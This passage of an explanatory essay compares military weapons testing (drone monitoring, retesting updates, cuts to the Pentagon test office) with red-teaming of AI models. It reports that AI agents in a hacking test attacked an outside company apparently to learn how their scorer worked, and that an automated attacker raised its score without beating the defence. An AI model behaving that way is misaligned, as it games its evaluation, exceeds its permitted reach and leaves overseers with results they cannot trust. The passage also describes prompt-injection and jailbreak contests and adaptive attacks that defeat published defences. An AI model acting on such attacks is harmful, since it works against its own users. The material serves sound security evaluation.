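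The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found that testing often ends with the operational test, even though an army learns much more about a weapon by using it. The board, which advises the defense secretary, recommended that new programmes build weapons that can report data on their own performance, that the services collect these data from training and operations, and that the Defense Department keep them in a shared repository.

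The board also recommended that acquisition offices fund teams to assess threats continuously with the intelligence agencies, because programmes set their requirements against one assessment of the threat and testers may judge the weapon years later against another. Its report distinguished physical limits, which change slowly, from features such as an enemy system's decision logic, which can change much faster. For example, the drone's designers could fix the requirements that depend on a truck's top speed early, and keep revising those that depend on its driver's habits.

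### What the forces have built

US forces are setting up organisations to help them adapt faster. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) describes a team that works on small drones and ground vehicles, starting with one-way attack drones. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said in October 2026 that US forces do not adapt new technology faster than their enemies. He called the goal "adaptation dominance", meaning that the forces and their suppliers should learn and update faster than before. The task force is also setting up a drone team to develop tactics and standards and to help the army's combat training centres evaluate new equipment.

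Another effort, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which has a target date of October 1, 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project will link operators with entrepreneurs in fast adaptation cycles. The Drone Dominance contests serve a similar purpose by letting companies improve their drones between rounds.

These efforts mainly address the fourth and sixth steps of the loop, changing a weapon and getting it to the troops. Neither of Vincent's accounts describes a shared log of failures, a rule for raising an alarm or a retest before release. The organisations are new and may be developing these without publicising them.

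### Cuts to the operational test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, could check whether programmes detect their own failures. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. He argued that the office did redundant work beyond its legal duties and slowed the fielding of weapons. Democratic senators objected that a much smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes.

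The Defense Science Board's report, written before the cuts, offers some support for both sides. It describes a programme under DOT&E's oversight in which developers could have delivered software for air operations centres much faster than reviews at fixed milestones allowed. It also found that milestone-based testing kept weapons programmes from benefiting from a faster route for software. These findings are a reason to change how DOT&E reviews updates, but they don't show that it had too many people.

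The same report cites problems that DOT&E had found in fielded or nearly finished systems. For example, training had not adequately prepared soldiers to use the advanced features of a command-post computer system. A programme office might have found such problems itself, but it has less reason than DOT&E to publicise them.

Henninger, in written answers to the Senate as nominee for director, described the director as the defense secretary's main adviser on operational testing. The law sets the director's duties, so the smaller staff has to choose which programmes to examine closely. Monitoring after fielding adds to the work, because someone independent should check how a programme counts its misses and sets its thresholds.

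### What a combat log can miss

In peacetime, the main problem is a shortage of engagements. An army that fires 40 of its drones a year would need two years to notice a fall in their success rate from 70% to 50%. Collecting data from training, as the Defense Science Board proposed, would provide more engagements, but the opponents in training are the army's own soldiers. The data may therefore be of little use for judging how the drones would perform against a foreign enemy's countermeasures.

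In war, misses often go unrecorded, because a crew usually knows when a truck explodes but may never learn what happened to a drone that lost contact. Suppose crews record every hit but only half of the misses. If the drone's true success rate is 70%, the log shows 82%, and if the true rate falls to 50%, the log shows 67%. An analyst who expects 70% from the original trials would see almost nothing wrong with 67%, and the chart would rarely raise an alarm. If he knew that the normal figure in the log was 82%, he could detect the fall, but it would take about 130 engagements instead of 80.

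Troops may also stop using a failing weapon before anyone has enough data. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2024 that people fighting for their lives will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside." That leaves a log of three failures with no explanation, so analysts should treat a sudden drop in use as a warning in itself.

An enemy can also defeat monitoring by waiting. If he discovers that heated decoys fool the drone, he might use them at once and save a few trucks a week, or keep them for the day of his main offensive. If he waits, the drone's record stays excellent until that day. If the army then launches 300 drones in the first hour of the offensive, most of them will be in the air before anyone has analysed the first misses. The army can reduce the damage by keeping a second type of drone with different sensors, but only its testers or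 spies can find the weakness beforehand.

### Retesting the repair

Updates can introduce new weaknesses. Some drones respond to jamming by returning to the last place they had a good signal, which should help them survive. According to The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian unit learned to use this response to keep Russian drones circling until they ran out of fuel.

A change outside the software can matter just as much, because a weapon's record before the change may not predict how it performs afterward. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the assessments that the Washington Post obtained, but Ukrainian officials said that a version adapted for ground launchers proved ineffective.

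Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. For the drone, testers should also repeat the enemy's latest tactic and the older ones that earlier updates countered, fly some ordinary missions, and let a new red team look for variations on those tactics.

Commanders will want to skip this when the drone is missing its targets, and a calculation based only on hits may support them. Suppose the drone is succeeding 50% of the time, units use it ten times a day, and a retest takes a week. If the update works, success returns to 70%, so waiting costs 7 × 10 × 0.20 = 14 hits. If the update is faulty, success falls to 30%. Noticing this takes about eight days and withdrawing the update another four, which costs 12 × 10 × 0.20 = 24 hits. With a probability q that the update is faulty, releasing it at once gives more hits if

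14(1 − q) > 24q

which is true when q is below 37%. Most engineers would expect to do better than that. But the calculation leaves out any fault that makes the drone attack an ambulance or its own side's trucks, and these are the strongest reasons for a retest. An army in a hurry could always run the safety tests and shorten the tests of effectiveness.

A military can release an update to a few units first. Suppose the whole force uses 500 drones a day and needs two days to withdraw a bad update after detecting the problem. If every unit has the update and it lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points, the force loses 200 hits over those two days. If only a tenth of the force has it, the loss is 20 hits. Choosing the first units at random also helps identify the cause of a problem. If the hit rate falls among those units but not the others, the update is probably at fault. A fall in both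 groups suggests that the enemy has changed tactics.

### When monitoring can replace testing

Patt's argument for fast updates implies that an army should sometimes field a weapon before it is fully tested and improve it in use. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, accepts that many improvements can be made in the field, but only if troops can already use the weapon. His example is an experimental rifle scope for Marines that needed batteries. Carrying spares was too great a burden for individual riflemen, and no amount of feedback from the field would have removed the need for spares.

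Monitoring can reasonably replace some tests of effectiveness when engagements are frequent, crews can see the results, engineers can repair faults quickly and a miss does little harm. An interceptor drone over empty fields may meet these conditions, particularly if the alternative is no interceptor. If it misses, the attack drone flies on as it would have without the interceptor, and engineers can study the result. The case for relying on monitoring is weaker if troops depended on the interceptor and gave up another defence.

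Monitoring works badly for rare and serious failures, even with good records. Suppose testers believe that the truck-hunting drone attacks a civilian vehicle in one of every 1,000 engagements, but an enemy who moves among civilian traffic raises this to one in 200. With the same threshold as before, the chart would take about 1,700 engagements to detect the change. By then, the drone would have attacked eight or nine civilian vehicles. An army should investigate the first attack without waiting for the chart, but it can do so only if someone sees and reports it.

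Testers could have looked for this fault before fielding, using empty cars and dummy warheads. Skipping that test means finding the fault in the field, where it harms the people in the vehicles. Unlike the soldiers who launch the drone, these people have no way to report a problem or take the drone out of use.

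## What red-teaming of general AI models shares with weapons testing, and what it does not

Companies that make general AI models also red-team them, which means looking for weaknesses before attackers find them. Some users try to jailbreak a model, or talk it into giving harmful information. Other attacks target AI agents, which are built on the same language models as chatbots but can also read a user's email, write software and spend money. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reading it will work against its own user.

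### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in simulations for the US government. The National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and other organisations later hired similar teams. Few AI developers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

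Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming has narrowed. A military red team was supposed to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. A narrow red team testing the truck-hunting drone would look for patterns that fool the camera, while a broader one would also ask whether drones are a good way to stop fuel convoys.

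The term "red-teaming" now also covers exercises without an enemy. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) describes a Pentagon search for problems with language models in military medicine. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the testers were more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses a Singaporean exercise that looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Such testers can find faults that would harm ordinary users, but they don't represent an opponent who studies the system to defeat it.

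### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Public contests come closer to a military red team. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. In one of the 41 scenarios, the agent checks its user's email, and the attacker tries to make it hide a message about an urgent deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its answer.

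Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants weren't running out of ideas when it ended.

A defeat rate of 0.5% would be excellent for a weapon whose enemy has one chance to stop it. But someone attacking an AI agent may be able to send thousands of emails. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

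The table compares the contest with a test of the truck-hunting drone.

| | Contest on AI agents | Drone test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the opponent? | Anyone who enters, from novices to experts | Soldiers or engineers chosen to represent an enemy |
| What may he know? | The conversation so far and the exact action he has to cause | Whatever the threat model allows, such as a captured drone |
| What counts as a defeat? | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | A miss or an attack on the wrong target |
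| How many trials? | About 21,000 per model | Dozens |
| Who sees the results? | Developers see attacks on their own models, and two government institutes see everything | The developer, the testers and others with clearance |

Because contestants knew more than most real attackers would, Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who sends a message, reads the reply and tries again in the same conversation. In a comparable drone test, the convoy could choose its tactic before each flight but not change it when the drone arrived.

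Weapons testers could borrow the contest's focus on concealment. A drone that hits a decoy and reports a destroyed truck does more harm than one that reports a miss, because the crew won't send another drone. If testers recorded only hits and misses, they would count the two failures as equal.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

The strongest finding the two fields share is that a defence can stop every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Researchers first showed this with image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after small changes to it.

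*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. The standard attacks calculated which small changes to a picture would push the classifier towards a mistake. Seven of the defences relied on making that calculation fail, but the classifiers still had their weaknesses, and the researchers developed other ways to exploit them. A drone test would similarly overstate the drone's robustness if the red team failed only because nobody told its members which of their tricks were working.

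By 2020, more developers were trying to test their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences whose developers had tried to do this. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

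The same problem has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Several of the tests used simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attacks came from a published collection, while the adaptive attacker was a search program that could revise its attack up to 800 times based on the agent's responses.

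| Model and defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter for suspicious text | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% |

GPT-5 Mini shows how misleading the fixed attacks were. It had no added defence and still got a perfect score against them.

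The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on another model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without this knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge. The eight-team layout described earlier would measure how much such knowledge helps an attacker against a drone.

These figures don't predict how often a drone would fail. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it took. Successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. A convoy commander who loses a truck with each failed attempt couldn't make that many, although an enemy with a captured drone could practise on it first.

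But the gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests has appeared in image classifiers, language models and the Go programs described earlier. The truck-hunting drone recognizes its targets with an image classifier, so its testers have good reason to expect a similar gap, though no public study has measured one in a weapon.

Some of the defences also made the agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without an added defence and 39% with PIGuard. Flying a repaired drone on ordinary missions again is meant to show whether the repair has similarly made it less useful.

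### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

The perfect score for people as a group is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people tried each scenario and the program had only one run at each. If the program had three independent runs at each scenario, each with a 69% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³). The real gain would probably be smaller, since some scenarios are harder than others.

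OpenAI's more recent *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against a group of models that were learning to resist it. On a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, it found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so part of the gap may reflect more attempts rather than greater skill. The result still weakens the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least against language models.

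GPT-Red first practised in a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one, much as a live trial checks a simulated defeat of a weapon. It met all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. This is only one case, and a vending machine is much easier to simulate accurately than a battlefield, because the attacker and the machine communicate through text in both the simulation and the real system.

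### Success rates without standards

Results from different red-teaming exercises are hard to compare. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the 67,634 they submitted. A report that gave only the first figure could make the models look four times as safe as a report that gave only the second.

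Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, either because the tests measured different things or because they measured the intended thing badly. For example, in Nasr and colleagues' human contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the model had no added defence, and 23.8% succeeded when it had a filter called PromptGuard. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Participants chose where to spend their effort, so the two rates may come from people of different skill, or from people who had already learned what worked. The planned Stryker test had a similar problem.

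Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge its success. Some exercises had no specific threat model. Testers with limited time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, leaving harder ones unexamined. Organisers published examples of their findings for only three of the six exercises, and nothing required them to report more.

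Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful, but say that treating it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". Their questions for organisers include what is being tested, whether the testers have the same resources as a real adversary, who will see the report, and who has to fix the problems.

The criticism is from early 2024, and reports on some later contests answer many of these questions. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, state their threat model, their rules for judging success and who receives the data. A weapons programme could also use these questions when it reports a red team's results.

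### Cheap attempts and quick repairs

The number of trials is probably the largest practical difference. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew about 1.8 million attempts from almost 2,000 people in a month. In the second Drone Dominance contest, soldiers flew an average of about 81 sorties with each type of drone. If a drone's true defeat rate were 0.5%, testers who flew 81 independent sorties would see no defeats about two-thirds of the time. With no defeats, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 3.6%.

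AI testers can also repeat an attack exactly, on a copy of the model that customers use, while testers on a range can't reproduce the same wind and light. Physical conditions limit the enemy too. He can't change every pixel in the drone's picture, as some attackers of image classifiers could, and he may have to drive past the drone to find out whether a trick works.

Developers of AI models can often repair a weakness soon after finding it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used an automated attacker to find weaknesses in a web-browsing agent already on the market, then patched them. To repair a weakness in its drones, an army may have to retrieve them, install new sensors and retrain crews. It therefore has more reason to look for weaknesses before fielding the drones, but it has fewer trials to find them.

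Secrecy does not sharply separate the two fields, because red-teaming of general AI models also restricts access to some findings. The organisers of the contest with 464 participants gave each developer the attacks on its own model and on openly available ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 successful attacks, all of them against an open model, and none of these worked on the closed models. Weapons programmes could use a similar arrangement, with one cleared office collecting the red teams' findings from every programme.

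Such an office would be useful because attacks often work on more than one system. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. In the earlier contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the less robust ones too. Drones from different manufacturers may use the same recognition model or similar training data, so testers should try a trick that beats one drone on the others. Differences in cameras and flight paths could keep some tricks from working on other drones.

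### When the system acts on its own test

Weapons testers usually worry about how the enemy and the developer might respond to a test. An advanced AI agent can also respond to the test it is taking. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

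Such a system may score well because it has learned how the test is scored. More trials wouldn't correct this, and could give the system more chances to learn about the test. The truck-hunting drone is unlikely to behave this way, because its software only looks for trucks and has no access to the testers' computers. The risk would be greater for an agent that plans missions over a military network and can run its own software. Testers would need to keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach and check the results it reports against records it can't alter.

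An automated attacker can exploit the scoring too. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score without defeating the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand. This is the same kind of false alarm as a simulated convoy that wins by merging its trucks.

### What each field has borrowed

Software tools have already moved from AI research to the military. DARPA's GARD programme developed defences against inputs that deceive AI. DARPA says that existing evaluations often use simplistic measures that may have little to do with security, and that the programme's researchers released a virtual testbed and a toolbox for assessing defences. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the programme's tools, and DOT&E now lists the testbed and toolbox as resources. IBM worked with the AI office to adapt the toolbox for military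 uses such as drones and surveillance, according to the conference presentation *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. This suggests that defence organisations want the tools, but none of these sources reports that the tools found a weakness in a weapon that other tests had missed.

Weapons testers have better evidence for adopting the principle that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works and can change their methods. The evidence comes from repeated experiments on dozens of defences, by researchers who were not selling weapons. SABER, with its four levels of access, already follows this principle in part.

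AI developers could also use the military's experience with designed experiments. Nasr and colleagues say their comparison would have been more reliable if every person had made the same number of attempts in each scenario. Organisers could also randomly assign participants to models with and without a defence, which would help explain results like the one for PromptGuard. The contest with 464 participants took a step in this direction by hiding the models' names and listing the models in a different order for each person.

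Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, but warn that its methods may not transfer well because AI systems behave probabilistically. An attack may fail once and then succeed when repeated exactly. Testers used to software that either has a vulnerability or doesn't might stop too early, whereas military statisticians routinely repeat trials.

AI developers also need held-out red teams. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the model now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but not that it works against other attackers. Recurring contests can supply fresh attackers if they attract new participants and use new scenarios. Gray Swan held further rounds of its contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*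 (2026), and followed them with a three-week public contest against agents in the form that customers use.
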